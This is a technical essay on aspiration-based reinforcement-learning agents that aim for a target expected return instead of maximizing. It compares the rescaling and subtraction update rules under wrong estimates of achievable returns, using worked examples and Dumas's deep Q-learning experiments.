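# When an agent misjudges which returns are achievable: errors in approximate return sets and the behavior that follows

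## What an agent must know about achievable returns before it can aim for a target

Research on planning and reinforcement learning usually gives an agent a quantity to maximize. An aspiration agent instead tries to bring the expected value of some total to a target, or into a range of acceptable values. Suppose a household robot shops once a week for a family that eats 21 apples a week. It is told to bring home about 21. This does not mean "at least 21", which would permit buying every apple in the market. If the family also likes to keep five apples in reserve, the target becomes 21 + (5 − x), where x is the number left in the bowl, so with two apples left, the robot aims for 24. It need not hit the target every time. Buses run late and shops sell out, but surpluses and shortfalls roughly cancel over many weeks, so the right average is usually enough, provided single trips don't stray too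 far from it.

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues that an agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of people's wishes will tend to exploit the imperfections, whereas an agent whose goal is an acceptable range can choose cautious ways to meet it. But an agent that aims for a target must know which totals it can reach. Dumas (2023), in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, notes that a maximizer can get by with poor value estimates as long as the best action still ranks first. An aspiration agent needs the values themselves to be accurate. For example, a robot that plans to pick up its last ten apples at a shop near home will walk past the earlier stalls, and if the shop has only four apples, it is too late to go back.

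### States, policies and returns

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, a probability distribution over the first state, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can use the whole history and can randomize, though many policies depend only on the current state.

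*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of this model but replaces the reward with a measured quantity r(s, a, s′), such as the change in the stock of apples, without assuming that more of it is better. The paper also assumes that every episode ends and that no state recurs, which holds if the state includes the time.

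The return is the sum of the measured quantity over an episode (their word is Total). An agent that tracks apples, pears and money has a vector for its return. Since chance affects which states follow, the return varies from run to run, and what a policy fixes is the expected return. Two functions keep track of it. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return still to come when the agent is in state s and follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return still to come when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

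Q^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V^π(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states. V^π(s) is the average of the action values in s, weighted by π's probability of picking each action, and is zero once the episode is over.

### The achievable set

The achievable set of a state contains every expected return that some policy can produce from there. The achievable set of an action contains every expected return that remains possible after the agent takes that action in that state. Dima and colleagues call both feasibility sets.

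With a single quantity the achievable set is an interval. Its upper end, the ceiling C, is the expected return of the policy that maximizes the quantity, and its lower end, the floor F, is that of the policy that minimizes it. Backward induction yields both: start from the terminal states, where ceiling and floor are zero, and work towards the beginning with

C(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + C(s′) ],  C(s) = the largest C(s, a) over all actions

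F(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + F(s′) ],  F(s) = the smallest F(s, a) over all actions

The agent can achieve any expected return in the interval from F to C, and by definition none outside it, because it can choose randomly between two policies at the start. To get an expected return A, it computes λ = (A − F) / (C − F), chooses the maximizing policy with probability λ and the minimizing policy otherwise, and follows the chosen policy throughout.

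Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove more generally that if every policy has a finite expected return, then with d quantities, choosing randomly among at most d + 1 deterministic policies can produce any achievable vector of expected returns exactly. In their example, a commuter can cycle or wait for a train during a strike, and cares about both the chance of arriving within 40 time units and the average travel time. No deterministic policy gives a better than 90% chance of arriving on time with an average below 27, but choosing randomly between always waiting for the train and switching to the bicycle after two failed attempts does. With several quantities, the achievable set is then a convex region instead of an interval, and Dima and colleagues approximate it with simplices, which generalize triangles and tetrahedra to higher dimensions.

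The coin toss proves that a target is achievable, but it is a bad way to achieve it. If anything from zero to six apples is possible and the target is three, the agent brings home six apples half the time and none the other half. An agent controlling the climate could hit a target mean temperature by gambling between a frozen planet and an overheated one. Practical algorithms therefore look for moderate actions at each step, which requires them to keep track of the target from one step to the next.

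### Passing the aspiration along

The agent's aspiration, A(s), is the expected return it currently aims for. With one quantity and one target number, a step works as follows.

The agent gives every available action an action aspiration A(s, a), the expected return it would aim for if it took that action. This is A(s) itself when A(s) lies between F(s, a) and C(s, a). When A(s) lies outside, the agent takes the nearer end of the interval, an operation known as clipping (after which it has to maximize or minimize if it takes that action). Then it picks two candidates: an under-achieving action a⁻ whose action aspiration is at most A(s), and an over-achieving action a⁺ whose action aspiration is at least A(s). Such a pair always exists if A(s) is achievable. The agent takes a⁺ with probability

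p = (A(s) − A(s, a⁻)) / (A(s, a⁺) − A(s, a⁻))

and a⁻ otherwise, so that the two action aspirations average out to A(s). If they are equal, any p will do. Many pairs may qualify, and the SatisfIA overview, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, uses that freedom for safety, by having the agent favor candidates that score well on separate safety and performance criteria.

After the action the agent finds itself in a new state s′ and needs a new aspiration. One way to get it is the subtraction rule, which takes off whatever has just come in:

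A(s′) = A(s) − r(s, a, s′)

Dumas calls this the hard update, and divides the right-hand side by the discount factor when later rewards count for less. The rule is natural, since a robot that aims for 24 apples and has bought 10 should aim for 14 more. But the new aspiration can fall outside the achievable set of the new state. In Dumas's example, the agent aims for 10. On one branch the first action brings in 15, which leaves an aspiration of −5 that the agent can't meet because it has no way to lose reward. On the other branch the first action brings in 1, and the agent then collects the missing 9. The average return is 12.5 because the second branch ends at 10, which doesn't offset the excess on the first.

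The rescaling rule avoids this. The agent works out where its action aspiration lay between floor and ceiling, and takes up the same relative position in the new state:

λ = (A(s, a) − F(s, a)) / (C(s, a) − F(s, a))

A(s′) = F(s′) + λ · (C(s′) − F(s′))

Rescaling always places the new aspiration between the agent's estimated floor and ceiling for s′. The gain just received enters the formula only implicitly, because F(s, a) and C(s, a) include the coming step's gain while F(s′) and C(s′) do not. When an action has only one possible outcome and the floors and ceilings are exact, rescaling reduces to subtracting the gain from the action aspiration. When the floors and ceilings are inexact, subtraction uses the gain actually received without checking whether the remainder is achievable, while rescaling keeps the remainder inside the estimated set without checking the estimate against the gains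 received.

### A shopping trip

In a toy problem from the same group of researchers, an agent starts at home and can stay there, walk to the market, or take the bus. Walking always succeeds. The bus reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the agent home with nothing. At the market, the agent buys one or two packs of three apples, so the market's floor is 3 and its ceiling is 6. Home has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 6. Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples.

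| Action at home | Floor | Ceiling | Action aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the candidates are staying home and walking, the agent walks with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6. If it walks, it arrives with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack, so the expected number of apples is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If the bus is a candidate, its action aspiration equals 2.5 and the agent takes it with certainty. The relative position is λ = (2.5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1/4. If the bus arrives, the new aspiration is 3 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75, and the agent buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If the bus fails, the aspiration drops to 0, the only achievable value. The agent aims higher at the market than it did at home to make up for the trips when the bus fails, so its expected return is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

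The subtraction rule gives a different result on the same bus ride. The ride brings in no apples, so the agent reaches the market still aiming for 2.5, which is below the floor there. It buys one pack, the closest it can get. Counting the failed trips, it averages 2 apples, half an apple short of its target, even though every floor and ceiling in the table is exact.

### The guarantee and its two conditions

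With the rescaling rule, the expected return equals the initial aspiration exactly, on two conditions: the agent's model predicts the transition probabilities correctly, and the initial aspiration lies in the achievable set of the starting state. Dima and colleagues establish the corresponding guarantee for whole sets of acceptable returns and any number of quantities. For a single target the proof is short and runs backwards from the end of the episode. Assume that the agent fulfills its aspiration from every state that can come next. Then the expected return after action a is

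Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + F(s′) + λ · (C(s′) − F(s′)) ] = (1 − λ) · F(s, a) + λ · C(s, a) = A(s, a)

The first equality follows from grouping the terms into a floor part and a ceiling part and applying the recursions for F and C. The second follows from the definition of λ. Each action therefore achieves its action aspiration, and the choice of p makes these aspirations average to A(s).

Both conditions fail in the cases that follow. A wrong model yields wrong floors and ceilings, and an agent that learns its floors and ceilings from experience can get them wrong even without an explicit model. The first equality then fails because the recursions no longer hold for the floors and ceilings the agent uses. The agent can compare the initial aspiration only with its own estimate of the achievable set, so it may accept a target that no policy can meet or reject one that it could have met.

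A single episode that misses the target is weak evidence of either failure, because the guarantee covers only the average return. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) compares the requested return with the expected long-term return of the chosen action, so luck in a single run does not affect the comparison.

### Satisficers and maximizers

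A satisficer, in Herbert Simon's sense, looks through its options until it finds one that is good enough. Here the term covers any agent that accepts every return at or above a threshold. On the shopping trip, a satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 is allowed to walk to the market and buy six apples, as a maximizer does, but an aspiration agent with a target of 2.5 is not.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer that can rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer's expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's. A commenter on the essay gave an example in which the satisficer must change to reach its threshold, which is 9 paperclips. A coin toss leads either to 8 paperclips or to an offer of 9, and turning down the 9 brings an offer of 10. Before the toss, an agent that will always settle for 9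 expects 8.5 and misses its threshold, while a maximizer expects 9. Another commenter objected that the incentive disappears if utility stops rising at the threshold. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer of a bounded function. That seems right, and it leaves little reason to treat satisficers as a separate, safer kind of agent.

The argument does not apply to an agent with a target below the ceiling. If the shopping agent aims for 2.5 apples, turning into a maximizer would give it six. Its policy must match a maximizer's only when its aspiration is at the ceiling, or when it takes an action whose ceiling is too low. The two designs differ less when the target is a range. Dima and colleagues point out that a range from some threshold up to the ceiling makes the agent a satisficer at first. But their algorithm shrinks the range as the episode goes on, and in later states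 its upper end can drop below the ceiling, which rules out full maximization from those states.

### Inner and outer estimates

At the start of the shopping trip, the true achievable set is the interval from 0 to 6. An inner estimate, such as the interval from 1 to 5, contains only achievable returns but leaves some out. An outer estimate, such as the interval from 0 to 8, contains the whole true set and also returns that no policy can produce. An aspiration of 2.5 falls within all three intervals. An aspiration of 5.5 is achievable, but an agent with the inner estimate would clip it to 5. An aspiration of 7 is out of reach, yet an agent with the outer estimate would accept it. An aspiration's slack is its distance from the nearest edge of the true set, so an aspiration of 2.5 has a slack of 2.5, and one of 5.5 has a slack of only 0.5.

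The same two ideas appear wherever an exact set would take too much computation to find. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) defines an inner approximation as a subset of the states that a physical system can reach, and an outer approximation as a superset. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) deals with the set of states from which a controller can stay safe. It describes an estimate inside the true boundary as conservative and one that extends beyond it as overly permissive.

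Whether an agent's estimate is inner or outer depends largely on how the agent builds it. If it evaluates a few policies correctly and counts only their mixtures as achievable, the estimate is inner, because the agent could run any of those mixtures. If it works out the best value of each quantity separately and combines them, the estimate is outer. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) uses both kinds. In its example, one policy reaches two target states with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, another reaches them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the question is which pairs of minimum probabilities some policy can satisfy. A planner that knew only the first policy would leave out the pair 0.2 and 0.7, which an even mixture of the two policies satisfies. A planner that knew only the separate maxima, 0.4 and 0.9, would include the pair 0.4 and 0.7,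 which no policy satisfies. The paper's algorithm tightens the two estimates until the gap between them is small enough.

Learned estimates have no such guarantee about the direction of the error. A network trained on past episodes might place the ends of the shopping interval at 1 and 8, too narrow at the bottom and too wide at the top, and the agent could not detect either error from those two numbers alone.

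## A four-day harvest with wrong estimates, worked by hand

An orchard is a simpler test case than the shopping trip because it involves no chance. An agent has four days to pick apples and should bring home 8. Each day it chooses an effort between 0% and 100% and picks that share of the daily capacity of 4 apples, fractions included. The least it can still pick (the floor) is always 0, and the most (the ceiling) is 16 on the first morning and falls by 4 each day.

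The agent could pick 8 apples in many ways, such as working at full effort for the first or last two days and idling for the other two. We assume that it spreads its effort evenly. Each morning it divides its aspiration by its estimated ceiling for the remaining days, and works at that fraction of full effort. With exact estimates, it starts at 8/16 = 50% and picks 2 apples. It then needs 6 of a possible 12, which is 50% again, and it continues at that rate until it has 8. The choice of update rule doesn't matter here, because rescaling and subtraction agree when nothing is random and the estimates are right.

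Now suppose the agent is wrong about the capacity. It knows that apples are proportional to effort, but it multiplies by the wrong number and never corrects it. This is somewhat artificial, since most agents would learn something from a day of picking, but *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* makes a similar assumption. Its working hypothesis is that the agent already has a fixed and sufficiently good model of the world, because decision rules are easier to study before learning is added. The orchard agent's model is fixed but not good enough. The results below come from applying the two update rules by hand.

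### Expecting 8 apples a day

In the first case, the agent has an outer estimate. It believes that it can pick at most 8 apples a day, twice the true maximum, so it puts the four-day maximum at 32. Its target of 8 looks easy, and it starts at 8/32 = 25% effort. It expects to pick 2 apples on the first day but picks only 1.

Suppose the agent uses the rescaling rule. Working at 25% should have brought 2 apples, and the agent believes that the other three days can bring anything from 0 to 24, so the estimated achievable set of that action runs from 2 to 26. The relative position of the aspiration is λ = (8 − 2)/(26 − 2) = 1/4. The same position between 0 and 24 gives a new aspiration of 6, so the aspiration has dropped by 2 although the agent picked only one apple.

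The next morning it works at 6/24 = 25%, and the same thing happens. Over the four days, its aspiration falls from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and finally 0, as planned, but the basket gains only one apple a day. The agent ends with 4 apples and an aspiration of 0, which it counts as meeting the target.

The subtraction rule takes off the apple that the agent really picked, which leaves 7 for the second day. The shortfall then carries over from one day to the next:

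| Day | Aspiration | Estimated ceiling | Effort | Apples picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 24 | 29% | 1.17 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 16 | 36% | 1.46 |
| 4 | 4.38 | 8 | 55% | 2.19 |

The agent picks about 5.8 apples in total. It never learns that its estimate is wrong, but it works harder each day because more of the target is left than it had planned for. On the last day it tries to pick all 4.38 remaining apples and gets half of them, which leaves it short of the target.

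### Expecting 1.5 apples a day

With an inner estimate of 1.5 apples a day, the agent calculates that it can harvest at most 6 apples in four days, so it wrongly concludes that the target of 8 is out of reach. It clips its aspiration to 6 and works at full effort. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) gives a corresponding rule for a learning agent, which takes the action with the highest estimated value if its aspiration exceeds the estimated value of every action.

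Full effort brings 4 apples on the first day. The clipped aspiration was at the top of the estimated set, so λ = 1 under the rescaling rule, and the new aspiration is again the estimated ceiling, now 4.5. The agent works at full effort on the second day too and reaches its target of 8 apples. It continues at full effort for the last two days and ends with 16, the most any agent could pick. It behaves as a maximizer would throughout, although its target was half the true ceiling.

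Under the subtraction rule the agent also starts at full effort, but the 4 apples count:

| Day | Aspiration | Estimated ceiling | Effort | Apples picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 89% | 3.56 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 3 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.15 | 1.5 | 0% | 0 |

It ends at about 8.15. The small excess remains because the agent can't put apples back on the tree. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* similarly explains that trained agents can cope with low estimates under subtraction because they may maximize at first but recover if they can stop collecting.

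### Where the error ends up

| Estimated daily capacity (true: 4) | Rescaling | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 apples (outer estimate) | 25% effort every day; total 4 | Effort rises from 25% to 55%; total 5.8 |
| 1.5 apples (inner estimate) | 100% effort every day; total 16 | Effort falls from 100% to 0%; total 8.15 |

Rescaling keeps effort constant, and the whole error appears in the total. With subtraction, the total stays closer to the target, but much of the error appears in the agent's later behavior, as it rushes after an overestimate and idles after an underestimate.

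For other estimates, let b be the estimated daily capacity. A rescaling agent works at an effort of 8/(4b) = 2/b every day, so it ends with 32/b apples, as long as b is at least 2. It misses its target by the same factor as its estimate is off. If it estimates the capacity at 3, for example, it ends with 10.7 apples. At b = 2, half the true capacity, the effort reaches 100%, and the agent becomes a full maximizer despite its moderate target. Every lower estimate produces the same behavior.

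For subtraction, suppose that k days are left and the aspiration is A. The agent works at an effort of A/(k·b) and picks four times that many apples, so the next aspiration is

A′ = A · (1 − 4/(k·b))

provided that A is between 0 and the estimated ceiling. With b = 8, the four days multiply the aspiration by 7/8, 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2, which leaves 2.19 of the original 8 apples unpicked. The last factor is the smallest, because on the last day the agent tries to get everything that is missing. With b = 3 the total is 8.3. With b = 2, where rescaling yields 16, subtraction yields exactly 8: the agent picks 4 apples, then 2.67, then 1.33, and rests on the fourth day.

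Even a much longer season doesn't give the subtraction rule enough time to remove the error completely. Suppose the season lasts 100 days and the target is 200 apples, so that 50% effort is still right, and the agent again expects 8 apples a day. Rescaling brings in 100 apples. Subtraction brings in about 174, a proportionally smaller shortfall than in the four-day case, but the agent spends the last six days at full effort because its aspiration then exceeds even its inflated estimate of what is still possible. An overestimate can therefore also produce a maximizer, though later than an underestimate does.

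Recomputing a rate from whatever is left is also useful outside aspiration agents. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) tests it on software agents that can make only a limited number of checks on the outside world. One version keeps a fixed target rate, and another multiplies that rate at every step by the remaining budget divided by the estimated number of remaining steps. On a benchmark called PM-Bench, with the smallest of four budgets, the recomputing version averaged 40.9 checks and had a quality score of 0.770, compared with 30.6 checks and 0.760 for the fixed-rate version. With the two largest budgets it again made more checks but scored no better. The budget is only an upper limit for these agents, so using more of it is not a success in itself, whereas an aspiration agent has to end at the right total.

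### Luck looks like error

Subtraction looks better in every cell of the harvest table, but the example behind the table involves no chance. Suppose the weather decides the yield, so that the capacity is 8 apples on a random half of all days and 0 on the others. The average is still 4, and the agent knows all this, so its estimates are exact.

A rescaling agent works at 50% every day, whatever the weather has been. It picks either 4 apples or none each day. Its total for the season averages exactly 8, as the method guarantees, but varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 4 apples.

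A subtraction agent works harder after a bad day and less hard after a good one. Its totals are closer to the target of 8 apples than a rescaling agent's, with a root-mean-square distance of about 2.7 instead of 4. But its average total is only 7.5, because its aspiration can leave the achievable set, as it did on the bus ride. In one season out of eight, the first three days all bring nothing, and the agent then needs 8 apples from a last day that yields 4 on average.

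So which rule is better depends on why the gains differ from the predictions. Rescaling ignores the difference, which is correct if the cause is luck, at least for an agent that cares only about the average. But if the model is wrong, rescaling preserves the error. In both cases the agent sees a day with fewer apples than expected, and neither rule includes a way to tell the causes apart.

### Finding out in time

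Unlike the earlier agents, this one corrects its estimates. It believes the capacity is 4 apples on each of the four days, but the true capacities are 4, 4, 3 and 0, perhaps because a frost is coming. The true ceiling at the start is 11, so the target of 8 is achievable and the agent is right to accept it. It starts at 50% effort and picks 2 apples on each of the first two days, as it expected, so it has no evidence yet that its estimates are wrong.

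Suppose the agent learns about the frost before the third day. It has 4 apples and can get at most 3 more. Under the subtraction rule, its aspiration is 4, which is above the corrected ceiling, so it takes everything it can get and ends with 7. Under the rescaling rule, it keeps its relative position of 1/2 and applies it to the corrected ceiling of 3. This gives an aspiration of 1.5, and it ends with 5.5.

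If the news comes one day earlier, the subtraction agent can still succeed. It has 2 apples, needs 6 more, and can get up to 7 more. It raises its effort to 6/7, or 86%, and reaches 8. The rescaling agent takes half of 7, which again gives it a total of 5.5.

| When the agent learns the true capacities | Subtraction | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Before day 2 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Before day 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
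| Before day 4, or never | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The right-hand column is odd because correct information about the future doesn't help a rescaling agent once it has fixed its relative position from a wrong estimate. The agent still takes half of whatever there is, and half of 11 is 5.5. To benefit from the correction, it would have to replace its relative position with one calculated from the original target and the apples already in the basket, which amounts to applying the subtraction rule once.

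The left-hand column depends on slack, the true ceiling minus the aspiration. At the start the ceiling is 11 and the aspiration is 8, so the slack is 3. Each day at half effort leaves 2 apples on the tree that the agent will not be able to pick later. After one day the slack is 1, and after two days the aspiration is 1 apple above what the agent can achieve. Replanning, which control engineers use routinely, can rescue the target only while some slack remains. The schedule affects how long the slack lasts as much as the size of the error does. An agent that worked at full effort from the start would have its 8 apples after two days, before the error mattered, but it would have taken the most extreme action available on both days.

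### Paying for a shortfall with risk

A wrong estimate can also make an agent's harvest uneven, even when the agent hits its average exactly. The orchard's true capacity is again 4, but the agent expects 5 apples a day, a fairly small overestimate. Under the subtraction rule, it picks 1.6, 1.7 and 1.9 apples on the first three days. It then needs about 2.8 more on the last day, whereas an agent with an exact estimate would need 2.

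That morning the orchard turns out to be closed. The agent can accept a guaranteed 2 apples from a neighbor or enter a raffle that pays 10 apples with 30% probability and otherwise nothing. The raffle pays 3 apples on average, so the achievable set runs from 2 to 3.

An agent that needs 2 accepts the neighbor's offer and ends with exactly 8 every time. An agent that needs 2.8 has to mix the two options, and enters the raffle with probability

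p = (2.8 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 0.8

The agent collects 10 more apples in 24% of cases, 2 more in 20%, and none in the remaining 56%. The average is 2.8, as it should be, but the standard deviation is about 4.1 apples. The overestimate has not lowered the expected return, but the agent will usually finish with about 5 apples and sometimes with 15.

Even a slight shortfall adds a lot of variance. For a need of 2 + p apples, the variance is 22p − p², so a need of 2.1, a shortfall of only 0.1, already produces a standard deviation of 1.5. If the need is 3 or more, the agent enters the raffle every time, as a maximizer would. The agent that expected 8 apples a day does this because it still needs 4.4 on the last morning.

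Dima and colleagues suggest keeping the variance low by having the agent prefer actions whose aspirations are close to its current one. This doesn't help on the last morning, when there are only two options and neither meets the need by itself. The preference could only help earlier, while there are several ways to stay on course, but the agent would then be relying on the same wrong estimate that caused the shortfall. A target range is more useful here. If any expected total from 7 to 9 were acceptable, an agent with 5.2 apples would need between 1.8 and 3.8 more. The neighbor's 2 apples fall within that range, so the agent could take them and skip the raffle.

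### Late haste with exact estimates

An agent can suddenly resort to extreme actions at the end even when all its estimates are exact, as an example from the researchers of the SatisfIA project shows. An agent has a week to come home with 14 apples, and on each of the seven days it can change its stock by at most six, by harvesting or eating. At the start it could end the week anywhere between −42 and 42, and it would need to add only two apples a day to reach 14.

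A caution rule meant to keep the agent from extreme actions looks one step ahead. Among the actions that keep the target within reach, the agent picks the one that changes the stock of apples least. On the first day it does nothing, since the other six days can bring 36 apples. It still does nothing on the fourth day, because three days at six apples make 18. On the fifth day, doing nothing would leave only 12 within reach, so the agent harvests 2. Because it delayed harvesting, it then has to take an extreme action on each of the last two days, harvesting the maximum of six apples.

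A different caution rule fails in the opposite direction. The agent picks the action that puts its aspiration nearest to the middle of what would still be achievable afterwards, to keep away from the edges of the achievable set. It harvests six apples on the first day, six on the second and two on the third, and then rests. When Dima and colleagues combined the two criteria by adding their squared distances, the agent still began with six apples, followed by four, two and one. They attribute these results to looking only one step ahead, since none of these rules accounts for what today's choice will require later. They also advise against letting safety criteria fully determine the action, and would keep the choice partly random.

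The waiting agent finishes at full effort, like the subtraction agent in the 100-day season, but their results differ. The waiting agent's aspiration never leaves the true achievable set, and the agent gets its 14 apples. However, it has no slack left by the fifth day, and from then on it depends on its estimate being exactly right.

Suppose the most the agent can really harvest in a day is 5 apples instead of 6. It waits for four days as before and harvests 2 on the fifth. It then needs 12 apples from two days that can yield only 10, and it ends with 12 in total under either update rule. The same overestimate does no harm to an agent that harvests 2 apples a day, because it never comes near the limit it has misjudged.

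## Deep Q-learning agents trained to hit a target return

Unlike the orchard agents, which started with fixed, wrong estimates, a learning agent produces its own. In 2023, Dumas trained several learning agents at the Potsdam Institute to see whether they could hit a target return. According to his project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, he did this work during a final-year bachelor's internship under Heitzig. The results are early and come from small test environments, but they are directly relevant to how learned estimates can fail an aspiration agent.

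Dumas started from Q-learning, a standard method for learning to maximize. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards

y = r + max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward it just received plus the highest estimated value in the next state (times a discount factor, left out here). Since y itself contains an estimate, the agent learns estimates from other estimates, a practice known as bootstrapping. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a value for each action. To keep y stable, the agent computes it with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only from time to time.

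### A fixed relative position at every step

Dumas's simplest agent, LRA (for "local relative aspiration"), has no target return. It has a fixed relative position λ, and in every state it aims for

A(s) = min Q(s, a) + λ · (max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a))

If no action has exactly this value, the agent mixes the two actions whose values lie just below and just above it. Training differs from Q-learning only in that A(s′) replaces the maximum in y. With λ = 1 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and with λ = 0 it minimizes the return.

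λ doesn't translate into a return in any predictable way. In one of Dumas's examples, the agent reaches a second state with probability λ and collects 20λ there on average, so its expected return is 20λ². With λ = 1/2 it expects 5, a quarter of the maximum rather than half. Someone who wanted a return of 10 would have to find λ ≈ 0.71 by trial and error.

### Rescaling with three learned functions

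The second agent, AR (for "aspiration rescaling"), starts from a target return and updates it with the rescaling rule. Dumas preferred rescaling to subtraction in theory because, in his two-branch example, an agent that uses subtraction aims for 10 but averages 12.5, even with perfect knowledge.

A Q-learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't calculate the floor and ceiling of each action as a planner does. AR therefore learns two more functions alongside Q:

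- an upper function, which it moves towards r + max Q(s′, a′)
- a lower function, which it moves towards r + min Q(s′, a′)

Q moves towards r plus a value between that minimum and maximum, set by the agent's current relative position. A parameter μ smooths this position from one step to the next, so that the agent doesn't swing between maximizing and minimizing.

The upper function gives the return for choosing the best action in the next state and then going back to the agent's usual, moderate behavior. The true maximum assumes the agent keeps maximizing to the end, so even after perfect learning, AR's estimated range lies inside the true one. The three functions also depend on one another and on the policy, which Dumas suspected would make learning unstable.

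The action rule in the pseudocode determines what the agent does at the edge of its range. If some values lie above the aspiration and some below, the agent mixes two actions, as LRA does. If all values lie above it, the agent takes the lowest-valued action. If all lie below it, the rule is "return argmaxₐ Q(s, a)", which is what an ordinary Q-learner does when it isn't exploring. The agent does this whether the target is too ambitious or the estimates are too low.

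### Two bounds trained separately

The third agent, LRAR, avoids some of the interdependence. Dumas first trains two LRA agents, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, and uses their value functions Q⁻ and Q⁺ as the lower and upper bounds. He needs no third network, because the expected return after an action is the aspiration clipped to the interval from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a). The target can change without retraining, and an error in one bound doesn't affect the training of the other.

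The two bounds need not be the extremes. For example, if the upper agent has λ = 0.9 and the aspiration lies above the estimated range, LRAR clips the aspiration to the top of the range and acts as the 0.9 agent would. That may be close to maximizing, but it isn't the same as the argmax in AR's pseudocode.

### Results in three small environments

Dumas tested the agents in three environments. In a repeated bandit, the agent chooses among several arms for a fixed number of rounds, and each arm gives a noisy reward with its own average. In a boat race on a small grid, the agent gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 for any other move. In an empty grid, it must find a goal square, and it receives a reward only on arrival, which shrinks with the number of steps taken. Dumas scaled all rewards so that the best policy earns 1 and averaged the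 results over 10 training runs with 100 evaluations each.

The LRA agents behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Their return rose in a straight line with λ in the bandit, where actions don't affect later states, and along what looked like a quadratic curve in the boat race. In the empty grid, the curve was noisier and dropped at λ = 1, where the agent is a plain DQN. Dumas found DQN unstable in this environment and had no time to tune it, so poor results there don't necessarily reflect a flaw in the aspiration agents.

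AR did worse than the subtraction rule it was supposed to improve on. In the bandit, its Q-values were too low, so it underestimated the feasible returns. Suppose an agent aims for 0.6 early in training, when its best action has an estimated value of only 0.2. It takes that action, and the rescaling formula calculates the next aspiration from 0.2, so the other 0.4 is lost.

Dumas corrected this by adding the difference A(s) − Q(s, a) to the new aspiration. When the agent can meet its aspiration by mixing two actions, these differences cancel out on average, so the correction matters mainly when the aspiration lies outside the estimated range. Early in training, the aspiration is usually outside that range. The agent then adds the missing 0.4 to its aspiration for the next state, where its estimates are just as low, and again chooses the highest-valued action. As a result, the corrected agent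 maximized during this phase.

To compare the rules, Dumas blended them with a parameter ρ. Without discounting, the new aspiration is

(1 − ρ) · (A(s) − r) + ρ · (A(s) − Q(s, a) + A′)

where A′ is the rescaled aspiration. With ρ = 0 this is subtraction, and with ρ = 1 it is corrected rescaling. For each combination of ρ and μ, he trained agents on ten different targets and measured the root-mean-square gap between the targets and the average returns. A small ρ was crucial for a small error, while μ had no clear effect.

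The LRAR results help to explain why. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, both LRA agents had settled on their final policies, but their networks still underestimated the values. At that point subtraction worked and rescaling did not. After 1 million steps, rescaling worked as well as subtraction, whose results had not changed.

In the empty grid, LRAR performed poorly even with separate bounds. Dumas's untested explanation is that the two LRA agents visited different parts of the room. The lower one mostly learned to stay in the starting corner, while the upper one learned to head for the exit, so each had little experience of the states that the combined agent would visit. He proposed training both bounds further on the combined agent's experience.

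### Why the right policy comes before the right values

A maximizer needs only the order of the values, so it still picks the best action when all its estimates are too low by the same amount. The same error can change which action an aspiration agent takes. Suppose the agent aims for 0.5 and has two actions with true values of 0.4 and 0.6. With correct estimates, it takes each action half the time. If both estimates are 0.2 too low, they are 0.2 and 0.4, and it always takes the better action. If both are 0.2 too high, it always takes the worse one.

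An agent can also rank actions correctly long before its value estimates reach the right size. Suppose a bandit has ten rounds, arm A always pays 0.1, arm B pays nothing, and all estimates start at zero. Each training update fully updates every estimate, using the previous version of the network. After one update, the agent values A at 0.1 and B at 0 in every round, which is enough for a maximizer to play perfectly. But the estimate of A's first-round value takes ten updates to reach the true value of 1, because each update makes the estimates account for only one more round.

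If an aspiration agent with a target of 0.5 uses these estimates after four updates, its estimated maximum return for the whole game is 0.4, so it treats the target as unreachable and chooses A. Under the rescaling rule, it stays at the top of its estimated range and chooses A ten times, for a total of 1. Under the subtraction rule, it needs 0.4 more after the first round, which its estimates allow, and it finishes with exactly 0.5. These outcomes match the pattern in Dumas's results at 100,000 steps, although his bandit had noisy rewards and his networks learned less evenly.

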